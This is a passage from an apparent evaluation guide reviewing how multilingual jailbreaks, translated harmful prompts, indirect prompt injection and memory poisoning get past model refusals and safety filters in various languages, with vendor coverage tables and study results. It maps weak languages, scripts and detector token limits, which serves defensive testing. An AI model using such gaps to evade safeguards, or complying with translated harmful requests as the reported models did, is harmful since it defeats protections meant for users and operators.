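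The score also combines blocking with logging, so it is not a block rate. A product gets full credit for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for blocking it without logging it, and 25% for logging it without blocking it. To find out how many Korean attacks got through, a buyer would have to ask for that scenario's results, separated by language and outcome.

### Vendors' lists of supported languages

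Vendors' lists are often more specific than certificates. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters for AI applications. *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines two levels of support. "Optimized and supported" means that AWS has tuned and tested the underlying models for the language, while "supported" means that it has only tested them. AWS warns that guardrails "are ineffective with languages that aren't supported" and strongly recommends that customers test the languages they intend to use.

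Language support depends on the safeguard and on which tier, or version, of it the customer selects. These are counts of entries in the documentation for AWS's European cloud as of June 2026, so a few languages with a second entry for another script are counted twice.

| Safeguard | Entries | "Optimized" entries |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks and harmful content, Standard tier | 84 | 17 |
| Prompt attacks and harmful content, Classic tier | 3 | 3 |
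| Denied topics (subjects the customer chooses to block), Standard tier | 100 | 17 |
| Denied topics, Classic tier | 3 | 3 |
| Sensitive information | 17 | 17 |
| Word filters | 3 | 0 |
| Checks that answers are grounded in a source | 3 | 3 |

Wherever only three languages are listed, they are English, French and Spanish. A customer on the Classic tier therefore has no listed protection against prompt attacks in German, even though German is among the best-supported languages on the Standard tier.

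Sixteen entries, including Hausa, Igbo, Zulu, Amharic and Somali, appear under denied topics but not under prompt attacks. Suppose a Nigerian bank uses Bedrock to block investment advice in Hausa. AWS lists Hausa for that purpose, but by its own warning the product is ineffective against prompt attacks in Hausa. A brochure's claim that the product "supports Hausa" would be true of the denied-topics safeguard but not of the prompt-attack safeguard.

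Language coverage can also depend on script. AWS lists Hindi for prompt attacks, but it lists Hindi written in Latin letters only for denied topics. Many people type Hindi that way, and attackers can too. Someone who tests only in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, would miss this difference.

As of November 2026, Microsoft said it had specifically trained and tested its Content Safety models in English, German, Spanish, Japanese, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It said the service can work in other languages but "the quality might vary", and that customers should do their own testing in all cases. Custom categories, which customers train on their own examples, worked well only in English at that time.

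An October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* lists the same eight languages for the detector of that name, which detects jailbreaks and prompt injections. The 2026 statement covers Content Safety models in general and doesn't name Prompt Shields in that sentence. The list probably still applies, but buyers who depend on the detector should ask Microsoft to confirm it.

Microsoft's eight languages are more comparable to Amazon's 17 optimized entries than to its full list of 84, because Microsoft has trained and tested its filter in all eight. Even this comparison covers only how the vendors prepared their models. Neither list gives a block rate or a false-alarm rate, and AWS's definition of "supported" doesn't require any particular test result. For error rates, buyers need independent measurements or their own tests.

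### Questions to ask about a certificate

A company may also point to a law, a code or a pledge, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, China's generative AI security standard or the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026. Signing or complying is not itself a test result in any language, so the buyer should ask about the tests the company ran. The same questions work for a certificate, a benchmark grade or a vendor's list:

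- **Which languages did you test, and in which scripts?** The answer should come from the test report and not from a roadmap. For prompt injection it should also separate the language of the attack from that of the surrounding document.
- **Which defense did you test, and with what settings?** A result for denied topics doesn't cover prompt attacks, and a result for one tier doesn't cover another. The version and test date should match the product on offer.
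- **How many attacks and harmless items were there in each language?** The AILuminate jailbreak benchmark has about 100 prompts for each hazard. Divided equally among twelve languages, they would come to only about eight per language.
- **Who scored the answers, and how often were they wrong in that language?** If a model judge did the scoring, its error rate in English is not enough. If the vendor scored its own product, the buyer should ask whether anyone else has checked a sample.

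## How models' own refusals hold up in other languages

Almost every deployed chatbot has some refusal training, even if its operator adds no filter. A tester who has only an English result must turn to published research to estimate how often the model would refuse in Swahili or Bengali. Reported attack success rates for translated prompts range from a few percent to more than 80%. Much of the variation comes from how researchers chose, translated and scored the prompts.

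### The 2023 findings

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate harmful English requests from a public collection and tested GPT-4 in 12 languages. Translation into low-resource languages raised the share of requests that got past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. In high-resource languages the share stayed below 15%, according to a later review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). The 79% counts a request as successful if it worked in any of the low-resource languages, so it describes an attacker who tries one language after another. The rate in any single language was lower.

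In the same month, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine languages. Three are high-resource (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), three medium-resource (Arabic, Korean and Thai) and three low-resource (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). The researchers first sent each translated prompt on its own, as an ordinary speaker of the language might, then added a popular jailbreak instruction in English to imitate a deliberate attack. The table gives the share of prompts that drew an unsafe response.

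| | GPT-3.5, prompt alone | GPT-3.5, with jailbreak instruction | GPT-4, prompt alone | GPT-4, with jailbreak instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63% | 72.06% | 0.95% | 28.25% |
| Average of the nine other languages | 10.19% | 80.92% | 5.96% | 40.71% |
| Unsafe in at least one of the nine | 44.76% | 99.37% | 27.30% | 79.05% |

Without the jailbreak instruction, the rate of unsafe responses rose as languages became scarcer online. For GPT-3.5, it rose from 4.34% in the high-resource group to 14.92% in the low-resource group, with Bengali worst at 28.25%. With the jailbreak instruction, GPT-3.5 gave unsafe responses to 72% of English prompts, and changing the language added only about nine percentage points. The most important result for security is that an attacker who can try all nine languages succeeds far more often than the average for one language suggests.

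The best-known Swahili figure from this dataset, a harmful-response rate of 83.49% on GPT-3.5, is easy to misread. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) compares it with its own tests of plain translated prompts, but the 83.49% must come from the test with the jailbreak instruction. For prompts alone, the three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) averaged 14.92%, so their rates add up to 44.76%. Bengali accounts for 28.25 points, which leaves 16.51 for Swahili and Javanese together, so plain Swahili prompts succeeded at most 16.51% of the time.

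By 2024, the effect of language on refusals already varied by model. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) describes a test of five models with 100 harmful prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 accepted harmful prompts more often in languages with fewer resources. The other three models showed no significant effect.

### Single prompts and longer conversations

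Marx and Dunaiski tested seven models in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. They translated MultiJail's English prompts with Google Translate, translated the results back, and compared them with the originals on three similarity measures. They kept only the 47 prompts that scored more than one standard deviation above the average for their language on all three.

These prompts mostly failed to get harmful responses when sent as single messages. Only DeepSeek-V3 responded harmfully to more than 10% of them, with 13.0% in Kiswahili and 17.4% in isiZulu. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation alone no longer gets past current safeguards, and they cite the fall from 83% as evidence of progress. But the correct 2023 figure is at most 16.5%, so DeepSeek's 13.0% is at best a small improvement. The other six models did better, but by much less than the paper implies.

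The study found no statistically significant link between language and harmful responses (p = 0.089). This is weak evidence that language made no difference, because English had the lowest rate of harmful responses for every model and the sample was small. A rate of 13% on 47 prompts means about six harmful responses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 25%.

The second experiment used conversations in which the harmful goal emerges over several messages. Marx and Dunaiski started with a public dataset of 537 conversations that human testers had used to jailbreak models. They applied the same translation filter, which left 55 conversations, and sent the user's messages to each model one at a time. The table shows the lowest and highest harmful-response rates among the seven models.

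| Language | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% | 83.6% |
| Afrikaans | 60.0% | 78.2% |
| Kiswahili | 41.8% | 70.9% |
| isiXhosa | 21.8% | 58.2% |
| isiZulu | 21.8% | 58.2% |

The Kiswahili rate of up to 70.9% is less alarming beside the English results, because these attacks exposed a weakness that exists in English too. A test suite of single English messages would miss it in all five languages. The comparison also favors English as an attack language, because every conversation in the dataset had already succeeded as an attack in its original form. The amount of training text doesn't explain how the languages ranked. Afrikaans and Kiswahili each make up 0.0095% of Common Crawl, yet the Afrikaans results were much closer to the English ones.

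IsiXhosa and isiZulu look safer than English, but the models also gave more irrelevant or nonsensical responses in those languages. Marx and Dunaiski attribute this to poor translation. They report correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between translation quality and jailbreak success, although correlations across a handful of languages are unreliable. The models may also understand the better-translated languages best.

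They then asked native speakers to correct the opening message and continue the conversation themselves with three of the models. The average success rate rose by 12.3 points in isiXhosa and 12.7 in isiZulu, which they took as confirmation that translation had been the obstacle. But it rose by 15.3 points in English, where there was no translation to fix. At least part of the gain probably came from people adapting to the model's replies. The Kiswahili rate barely changed, but only one person tested it.

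The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to a system released in late 2026. The difference between single messages and conversations is more useful to a tester, because passing a single-message test in English doesn't show how a model will behave in longer conversations, in English or any other language.

### A bypass rate across 79 languages

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, covers many more languages. The study, dated October 2026, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. It counts only prompts that a model handled safely in English:

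bypass rate = prompts answered safely in English but unsafely in translation ÷ prompts answered safely in English.

The mean rates of unsafe responses range from 21.9% to 44.4%. At the upper end, a model that passed an English test on 100 harmful prompts would give about 44 unsafe responses to the same prompts in an average language from the study.

The bypass rate excludes dangerous prompts that the model also answers in English, since translation did not cause those failures. It therefore measures what an English-only suite would have missed. It does not measure the total risk in the other language, because prompts that failed in English usually remain dangerous there.

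The rate is a poor basis for ranking models. Migone calculated it with three ways of conditioning on English safety, and nine of the ten models changed rank even though their responses stayed the same. In an invented example of how this can happen, two models face the same 100 harmful prompts in English. Model A answers all 100 safely, and Model B answers 60 safely.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
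| Prompts answered safely in English | 100 | 60 |
| Of those, answered unsafely in translation | 40 | 15 |
| Bypass rate on the model's own safe prompts | 40% | 25% |
| Unsafe in translation, among the 60 prompts both answered safely in English | 12 | 15 |
| Bypass rate on those 60 shared prompts | 20% | 25% |

Model B looks better than Model A in the third row and worse in the last. Model A refused the hardest prompts in English, so its denominator includes them, while Model B failed those prompts in English and was not tested on them again. A buyer comparing two vendors' bypass rates therefore needs to know whether both used the same prompts in the denominator.

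Chance can also inflate a bypass rate, because models don't always respond to the same prompt in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that a model answers every prompt unsafely 20% of the time in any language. If a tester translates only the prompts the model answered safely once in English, about 20% of them will still produce unsafe responses, even though language had no effect. Testers can estimate this baseline by running the same English prompts a second time, then subtract it from the bypass rate.

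Migone found that bypasses were concentrated in certain language families, broadly the same ones across models. Migone warns in the abstract that this shared ranking is confounded with "translation degeneracy", so some families may rank as risky because the translations into them broke down. The differences between models in how they handled the families persisted under every control. It is therefore safer to conclude that models are weak in different languages than that one language family is inherently more dangerous.

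### The study's commercial background

Migone is vice president of research and innovation at Welo Data, according to a company press release (2026). The company sells multilingual AI training data and evaluation services, so it benefits if customers believe testing in English is inadequate. It had already publicized a study with the same numbers of models and languages. MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer* names another employee, David Harper, as that study's lead author.

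Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes a test that drew prompts from public sets, including MultiJail, used commercial machine translation, and had an automated grader label each response safe or unsafe. The 210,000 responses work out to about 266 prompts for each model in each language. The article reports "high agreement" between the grader and human experts but gives no figure, and it ends by inviting readers to have their own models tested.

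The commercial interest is a reason to check the method, and the October paper holds up fairly well. It discloses two limitations that don't help to sell an audit: its rankings are unstable, and translation problems affect the pattern across languages. The earlier article instead presents translation as a dependable way around safeguards and says language family was "a strong predictor" of unsafe responses.

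Welo Data's public leaderboard should be interpreted with more caution. It tests nine models on 50 harmful prompts, which Welo Data says it chose "to maximize the gap" between English and low-resource languages. Welo Data also favored low-resource languages with the largest gaps. All nine models were less safe outside English, but choosing the prompts and languages this way made that result much more likely. The leaderboard can help developers find weak spots, but it doesn't measure the gap for a typical prompt or language.

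### Models that fail more often in English

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested newer models on MultiJail and found that some were less safe in English than in low-resource languages. The 16 models came from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. Most ran at four levels of output randomness, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered all 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, producing 1.9 million responses, which GPT-5.2 judged for safety.

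An attack success rate combines several causes of failure. The model may be generally unsafe, the prompt may be hard to refuse, or the language may cause trouble. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method for estimating test-takers' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the models are the test-takers:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

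The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. Four of the parameters carry the main argument:

- θ is how safe the model configuration is in general.
- β is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- γ is how much harder a language makes all prompts.
- τ is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, after allowing for β and γ.

The parameter δ adjusts a model's safety for a particular language, and α measures how sharply a prompt separates safe models from unsafe ones. In English, γ, τ and δ are all zero.

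In an example with invented values, a model with θ = 3 has an 88% chance, or σ(2), of responding safely in English to a prompt with β = 1, when α = 1 and δ = 0. In a language with γ = 0.5, the chance falls to 82%. If the prompt is also unusually difficult in that language, with τ = 2, the chance falls to 38%. An average over many prompts could hide this last case, which is the one an attacker would look for.

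Of the 61 configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Most models ran at four settings, so the 22 configurations represent far fewer independent models. The gap was large for Grok, which responded unsafely to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. It matters little in practice for DeepSeek, whose overall rate of unsafe responses was only about 3% at every setting.

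One possible explanation is that Grok didn't understand the Bengali prompts and gave harmless but useless replies. Zhang and colleagues used another model to check Grok's responses for signs of incomprehension and found them in only 2.2%. Correcting for these responses changed the attack success rate by less than one percentage point. They also read 300 responses from the affected configurations and found detailed compliance in English alongside short refusals in low-resource languages.

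Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on XSafety, a different multilingual dataset, and again counted 22 reversed configurations, this time out of 53, but the set had changed. Eight fewer Grok configurations showed the reversal, and eight GPT configurations were added. The reversals therefore appear to be real, but whether a particular model is weaker in English may depend on the prompts. The researchers don't know the cause.

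If a model refuses harmful requests more reliably in other languages than in English, an English-only suite underestimates its safety in those languages. Testers can't tell from the English score whether a model follows this pattern, so they can't assume that the score is an underestimate.

The parameter τ shows where the gaps are. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts that could show a gap were harder than the general effect of the language would predict, compared with 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The largest values of τ clustered in concrete subjects such as theft and weapons, and values were lower for abstract subjects such as discrimination. A short translated suite that includes only hate speech could therefore miss the most serious failures.

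The method can make predictions even for a language with no test results. When Zhang and colleagues withheld one language at a time, the model still separated safe from unsafe responses well, with an AUC of 0.875 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Such predictions have to rely on what is known about the models and prompts, but they can help a tester decide which prompts to translate first. AUC measures only how well the predictions rank cases, so a high value doesn't mean the method can predict the block rate in an untested language.

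### Why the results differ

Results on the MultiJail dataset offer little evidence that newer GPT models are safer across languages than GPT-4 was in 2023. GPT-4 gave unsafe responses to about 5.5% of plain prompts, averaged over all ten languages including English. The newer GPT configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested ranged from 4.2% to 6.6% on the same dataset. The comparison is rough because some of the newer configurations were small "mini" models and the judges differed.

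The choice of prompts and languages matters more. In 2023, two teams tested GPT-4 and counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of several low-resource languages. Yong, Menghini and Bach got a 79% success rate using AdvBench requests and Google Translate, while Deng and colleagues got 22.86% using MultiJail, human translators and only three low-resource languages. MultiJail's developers intended all 315 of its prompts to be harmful, but when Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate them, it classed 45 as benign or mostly harmless.

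Results can diverge even for one model in one language. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of 572 harmful prompts in Yoruba. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that the same model gave unsafe responses to at most 8 of 75 prompts (10.7%) in each of five languages, including Yoruba. The two studies used different prompts and model judges, and no Yoruba speaker checked the second study's labels, so neither figure can safely be quoted as the model's overall rate of unsafe responses in Yoruba.

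More recent tests also gave mixed results. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that translated prompts broke the safeguards of four open models 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini refused 97.4–99.5% of requests across nine configurations that assigned languages to different parts of the prompt. Its comparisons involved Spanish and Chinese, both high-resource languages. The safety institutes' joint test falls between these two, with non-English results within about 10–15% of English. The benchmark *Minionese* shows that script and code-switching can also change the result.

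The studies reach different conclusions about translation quality, but they measured different things. Marx and Dunaiski, who compared average results for a few machine-translated languages, call it the critical factor. Zhang and colleagues, who compared individual prompts, find that it explains only about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers had translated most of those prompts well, and if nearly all the translations are good, quality can't explain much of the remaining variation.

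Even in MultiJail, native speakers found notable problems in 11% of the 945 translations they checked. The prompts with the most extreme values of τ contained six severe translation errors. One error changed a request about stealing a car into a request about warming it up.

Bad translation can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. If the model can't understand a prompt, it may produce nonsense, and the attack fails. If the translation loses the harmful meaning, the model may give a helpful and harmless answer that a careless scorer counts as a successful attack. In the EU-language study, 2 of the 19 harmful prompts that a model accepted in Latvian had become harmless in translation. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) raises the same concern about AI agents, since weakened requests could make a model more willing to call a tool.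 That paper used several AI models to check whether each translated request kept its meaning and intent.

The treatment of irrelevant and garbled responses differs between studies too.

| Study | Who translated the prompts | How the study treats a response that misses the point |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Native speakers | As invalid, but still part of the total |
| Marx and Dunaiski | Google Translate, best translations only | As unrelated, grouped with harmless responses in the test for a language effect |
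| Welo Data | Commercial machine translation, with sampled checks | As safe or unsafe, the only two labels |
| Zhang and colleagues | Native speakers, for MultiJail | As missing if invalid, with a separate check of Grok for incomprehension |

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful prompts in one language, refuses 50, gives harmful answers to 20 and produces gibberish for the other 30 (invented numbers). Its unsafe rate is 20% if the tester keeps gibberish in the total and 29% if the tester removes it. A tester could correctly report either that the model was 80% safe or that it refused only half the prompts.

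Irrelevant responses are not a reliable defense against harmful requests. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that GPT-4 gave relevant responses in only 80% of cases in low-resource languages, compared with almost 100% in high-resource ones. A later version that understands the language better may give harmful responses in some of those cases, even if its refusal training stays the same. A tester should therefore count refusals, harmful answers and irrelevant responses separately, and repeat the test when the model's language ability improves.

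## How filters and prompt-injection defenses hold up in other languages

A filter and the model behind it can differ in the languages they handle well, because they may have different training data or come from different vendors. A chatbot that writes fluent Burmese may therefore sit behind a filter that barely recognizes the language.

### Why filters have language gaps of their own

Training data is the most obvious cause. Developers train filters on labeled examples of harmful and harmless text, most of it English. Multilingual collections can also have little coverage of whole regions. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) point out in *SEA-SafeguardBench* that the test set for the filter PolyGuard covers 17 languages but only one from Southeast Asia.

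A filter's tokenizer can add to the problem because it often splits text into more tokens, the units a model processes, in languages that were rare in its training text. *BabelArena* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents in 23 languages, found that agents used up to about twice as many input tokens in low-resource languages as in English for the same tasks. This matters if a filter reads only a fixed number of tokens, as does one detector discussed below, which has a limit of 256. If a Bangla email needs twice as many tokens as its English version, the detector covers half as much of it and can miss an attack near the end.

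Fixed patterns work only in the languages someone wrote them for. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that stops coding agents from leaking confidential material, tested on synthetic prompts, 34% of them in Korean. The most useful change during development was adding a rule for Korean confidentiality markings. The filter already used a language model to interpret prompts, but the model's general knowledge of Korean had not been enough.

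The greatest exposure comes from a weak filter in front of a fluent model. A harmful request succeeds only if the filter misses it and the model then complies:

share of requests that succeed = filter's miss rate × model's rate of harmful answers to the requests it receives.

Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful requests in English, and the model gives harmful answers to 20% of the requests that get through (these numbers are invented). Of 1,000 harmful requests, 10 succeed. In another language, the filter misses 40%, but the model understands the language poorly and gives harmful answers to only 5% of those, so 20 succeed. If the next version of the model is more fluent and gives harmful answers to 20%, 80 succeed. The filter's old test results still look valid because the filter has not changed, even though more harmful requests succeed.

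A model's fluency in a language can make attacks more effective. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models in ten languages. Qwen2.5-7B answered plain harmful requests unsafely 11.5% of the time in English and 47.5% in Telugu. With one type of jailbreak, English had the higher rate, at 99.0% compared with 58.0% in Telugu. The paper suggests that models follow elaborate jailbreaks better in the languages they know best.

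### Measured performance of content filters

Tasawong and colleagues compared about two dozen filters and general-purpose models in English and seven Southeast Asian languages: Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese. For the general part of the test, they took 600 prompts with responses from English benchmarks, translated them with Google's translator and had fluent speakers correct the results. The table gives AUPRC scores for prompts. AUPRC measures how well a filter ranks harmful items above harmless ones across all thresholds, and a perfect score is 100.

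| Filter or model | English | Average of seven languages | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted as a filter | 94.9 | 92.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 94.1 | 90.6 | 3.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 90.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 92.6 | 84.6 | 8.0 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 8B | 92.2 | 85.2 | 7.0 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 0.5B | 91.3 | 75.8 | 15.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 | 78.3 | 9.7 |
| Lakera Guard | 82.4 | 72.6 | 9.8 |
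| Azure AI Content Safety | 80.0 | 74.5 | 5.5 |
| Google Model Armor | 79.1 | 72.5 | 6.6 |

Scores fell by an average of 5.7 points across all the systems and were lowest in Tamil and Burmese. Llama Guard 4's score fell more than twice as much as that of the older, smaller Llama Guard 3, so each new version of a filter needs to be retested in every language. The four commercial services at the bottom are harder to compare with the rest because such services often return coarse grades like "low" or "high" instead of a precise score.

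AUPRC summarizes a filter's performance across all thresholds, but a deployed filter uses only one, so AUPRC doesn't give its block rate. The usual threshold of 0.5 worked poorly for two of the filters, which did best at around 0.1. If a filter also gives harmful text lower scores in Burmese than in English, it will block fewer Burmese attacks than the table suggests when its threshold is chosen using English text.

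The filters seem to lack local knowledge as well as local languages. Another part of the benchmark asks for content that encourages things people should not do in a particular country, such as breaking a local taboo. Scores for these prompts were about 36 points lower than for the general ones, both in English and in the local languages. Some of that gap may be an artifact, because prompts labeled "sensitive" counted as safe, and AUPRC tends to be lower when harmful items are rarer. But scores for responses were also about 21 points lower, even though "sensitive" responses counted as harmful.

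*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* tests a way to avoid training a filter for each language. Its detector blocks any message whose embedding is close enough to that of any of 13,811 known English jailbreaks. The table gives block rates for the study's main embedding model, with the false-alarm rate held to 1%. The ranges cover three languages and two translation systems.

| Test set | English | Russian, Chinese and Arabic |
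|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection-safety, the source of the codebook | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| Safe-guard-prompt-injection, mostly standard attack templates | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench, varied harmful requests | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0, broad unsafe content | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

The detector works well on only one of the four sets. On Aegis it misses more than 93% of harmful prompts in every language, and it misses the most in English. A test that only compared other languages with English would not reveal this failure. The method depends on attacks resembling ones already in the codebook, and an ordinary harmful question may not.

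The study's results for complete systems are harder to interpret. On the first set, the detector reduced successful jailbreaks by an average of 96.2%. It could hardly have done so while blocking only 20–26% of attacks, unless the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded were unusually easy to catch. The reduction probably comes from a threshold that flags more prompts. Elsewhere, the study reports a setting that catches 98% of the English attacks in this set but also blocks 80% of the harmless prompts.

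Atil and colleagues tried two simple defenses, with equally uneven results. One prompted the model to check its own answer. When tested on Qwen2.5-7B with 200 plain harmful requests per language, it cut the share of unsafe answers from 17% to 3% in Swahili but raised it from 11.5% to 27.5% in English. A tester working only in English would have rejected this defense and missed that it reduced unsafe answers in Swahili.

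The other was a small multilingual classifier that screened the model's answers. Trained on answers from Qwen2.5-7B, it reached an F1 of 0.89 on further answers from that model. On the other five models' answers to plain requests, F1 fell to 0.68 and only about 55% of its alarms were correct. Unsafe answers were rarer for most of those models, which would lower the share of correct alarms even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same. The languages with the best and worst results also changed with the classifier's design, so a language ranking for one filter doesn't reliably apply to another.

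### Prompt injection in mixed languages

Three 2026 studies of indirect prompt injection differ in whether they changed the language of the attack, the document or the user's task. *MIPIAD* (Muhtadi and Tazwar, 2026) put everything in either English or Bangla. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) changed only the document's language. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) changed only the language of the user's task. The table shows all eight combinations of English and one other language across the attack, document and task.

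| Attack | Document | User's task | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | English | All three |
| English | English | Other | Demirkiran and Ernstberger |
| English | Other | English | Pulipaka and colleagues |
| English | Other | Other | None of the three |
| Other | English | English | None of the three |
| Other | English | Other | None of the three |
| Other | Other | English | None of the three |
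| Other | Other | Other | Muhtadi and Tazwar |

The case in the fourth row may be common in practice. English attacks on pages in other languages are frequent in Chen and colleagues' collection, and someone who visits a Japanese page is likely to instruct the agent in Japanese.

#### Everything in Bangla

Muhtadi and Tazwar built their test from an English benchmark of emails, tables, questions and answers, abstracts, and code. They machine-translated the attacks and the documents into Bangla, then inserted attacks at the start, middle or end of the documents. Keeping every translation of a document in the same split makes the test stricter, because the detector can't train on an English email and then be tested on the same email in Bangla. Using only attack categories that are absent from the training data also makes it stricter.

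The paper's main detector combines a small language model with statistics on short sequences of text. It caught 89% of attacks, and the published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 11% of harmless inputs. The 11% estimate depends on correcting the paper's stated ratio of about ten attacks to each harmless input. Another detector in the results flagged every input and was right 71.4% of the time, so attacks must make up 71.4% of the test, or about 2.5 for each harmless input.

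The detector's F1 differed by about five points between the two languages. Some of the others came closer to parity for a bad reason. One differed by only 0.2 points because it flagged everything. Muhtadi and Tazwar warn that their parity score must be read alongside the results for each language.

They then put the detector in front of seven models. It added a security notice in both languages to the model's instructions instead of blocking suspicious content.

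| Average of seven models | English | Bangla |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate without the defense | 31.1% | 26.0% |
| Attack success rate with the defense | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Reduction in percentage points | 9.9 | 5.8 |

The defense did much less in Bangla than in English, but the two languages looked equally safe with it on because the models had obeyed fewer Bangla attacks to begin with. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, was more vulnerable in Bangla even without the defense, which reduced its attack success rate from 41.1% to 10.7% in English but only from 45.0% to 32.7% in Bangla. Machine translation may have weakened some of the Bangla attacks, so attacks written by native speakers could give different results.

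#### English attacks in other languages' documents

Pulipaka and colleagues studied memory poisoning, in which planted text makes an assistant save a false "memory" about the user that affects later conversations. To test other languages, they used 200 documents, ten in each of 20 languages from Amharic to Spanish, and left the attack in English. They describe the documents as translated, but according to the paper's data section, 188 came from a collection of BBC articles and 12 from Wikipedia. Most of the documents are probably original texts, so they differ from the English ones in subject as well as language.

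Without a defense, most attack success rates were close to those for English documents containing false memories about a user's preferences and beliefs. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 99.5% of cases, compared with 99.8% in English, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66.0%, compared with 64.2%. Kimi-K2.6's rate was lower than in English, at 87.5% compared with 95.0%.

One defense marked the document as untrusted and told the model not to save memories from it. For GPT-5.4, this worked much less well when the document was not in English. The same attack, adapted to the defense, succeeded in 26.4% of cases with English documents and 49.5% with documents in other languages. Testing only in English would have missed the higher rate.

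This half-translated design can test whether a defense still works when an English attack sits inside a foreign-language document, but not how a model or detector handles an attack written in Amharic. It can also show whether the foreign-language text itself protects a model from the English attack, which it mostly doesn't. The change of language may even make the attack easier to detect. When Pulipaka and colleagues asked five models to find the planted text, the three strongest located it more accurately in the multilingual documents than in either set of English ones. The results also pool all 20 languages, so even a swing from 0% to 100% in one language would move the total by only five percentage points.

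#### Requests in the user's language

Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested 19 filters that approve or block each action an agent is about to take. They translated 58 user instructions into German, French and Turkish, and for some of the filters also into Swahili and Amharic. They kept the attacks, the documents and the agent's 1,220 recorded steps the same. They used English paraphrases and harmless changes in spacing as controls, to separate the effect of language from the effects of wording and random variation.

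The most capable general models shifted by about one percentage point at most. Medium-sized open models tended to block more harmless actions. Nemotron 3.5 30B's false-alarm rate, for example, rose by 4.7 points with German requests and 5.0 with Amharic. Some small models missed more attacks. Nemotron Nano 9B's block rate fell by 7.4 points with Amharic requests and 4.5 with French, a high-resource language. Some individual cases changed far more than the averages. When one instruction was translated into Turkish, a filter built for agents blocked 92% of the related steps, up from 12%.

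Some of this may come from the half-translated design, since the additional changes in verdicts were concentrated in steps where the agent's recorded reasoning repeated the original English request. In a real Turkish session, the agent might reason in Turkish, which would remove the mismatch. Stable verdicts can also be misleading. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave identical verdicts in every language because the request made no difference to its decisions. Its verdicts were also the same when the researchers withheld the request.

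#### How little evidence there is

Research on prompt injection is far behind research on jailbreaks, where studies have covered 79 languages and collected as many as 1.9 million responses. Of these three injection studies, only the Bangla one translated the attacks, and it used machine translation. The BrowseSafe++ benchmark from Chen and colleagues has too few attacks in most languages to fill the gap.

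Newer multilingual benchmarks for agents mostly do not test prompt-injection defenses. *BabelArena* and *WorldBench* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) test whether agents complete ordinary tasks, in 23 and seven languages respectively. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) covers safety in seven languages, but its illicit requests come from the user. Researchers could insert attacks into these benchmarks' existing tasks instead of building multilingual environments from scratch.

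### Do multilingual filters or translation close the gap?

GPT-4o lost only 2.6 points in the Southeast Asian comparison, and the strongest general models barely changed when users' requests were in another language. For the largest models, these results give some support to the argument that modern filters are multilingual and so don't need testing in each language. But a small drop on translated prompts is weak evidence of how well a filter handles local content, where even GPT-4o scored only 65.2 in English.

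Large models are also expensive to use as filters. Chen and colleagues put the cost of their own small injection detector at about $0.18 per 1,000 web pages, compared with $18.95 to $180.61 for leading general models. The small detector also had the best overall scores, so buyers have good reason to choose it. But those scores come mostly from English attacks, and the other studies found many of the largest language gaps in small filters.

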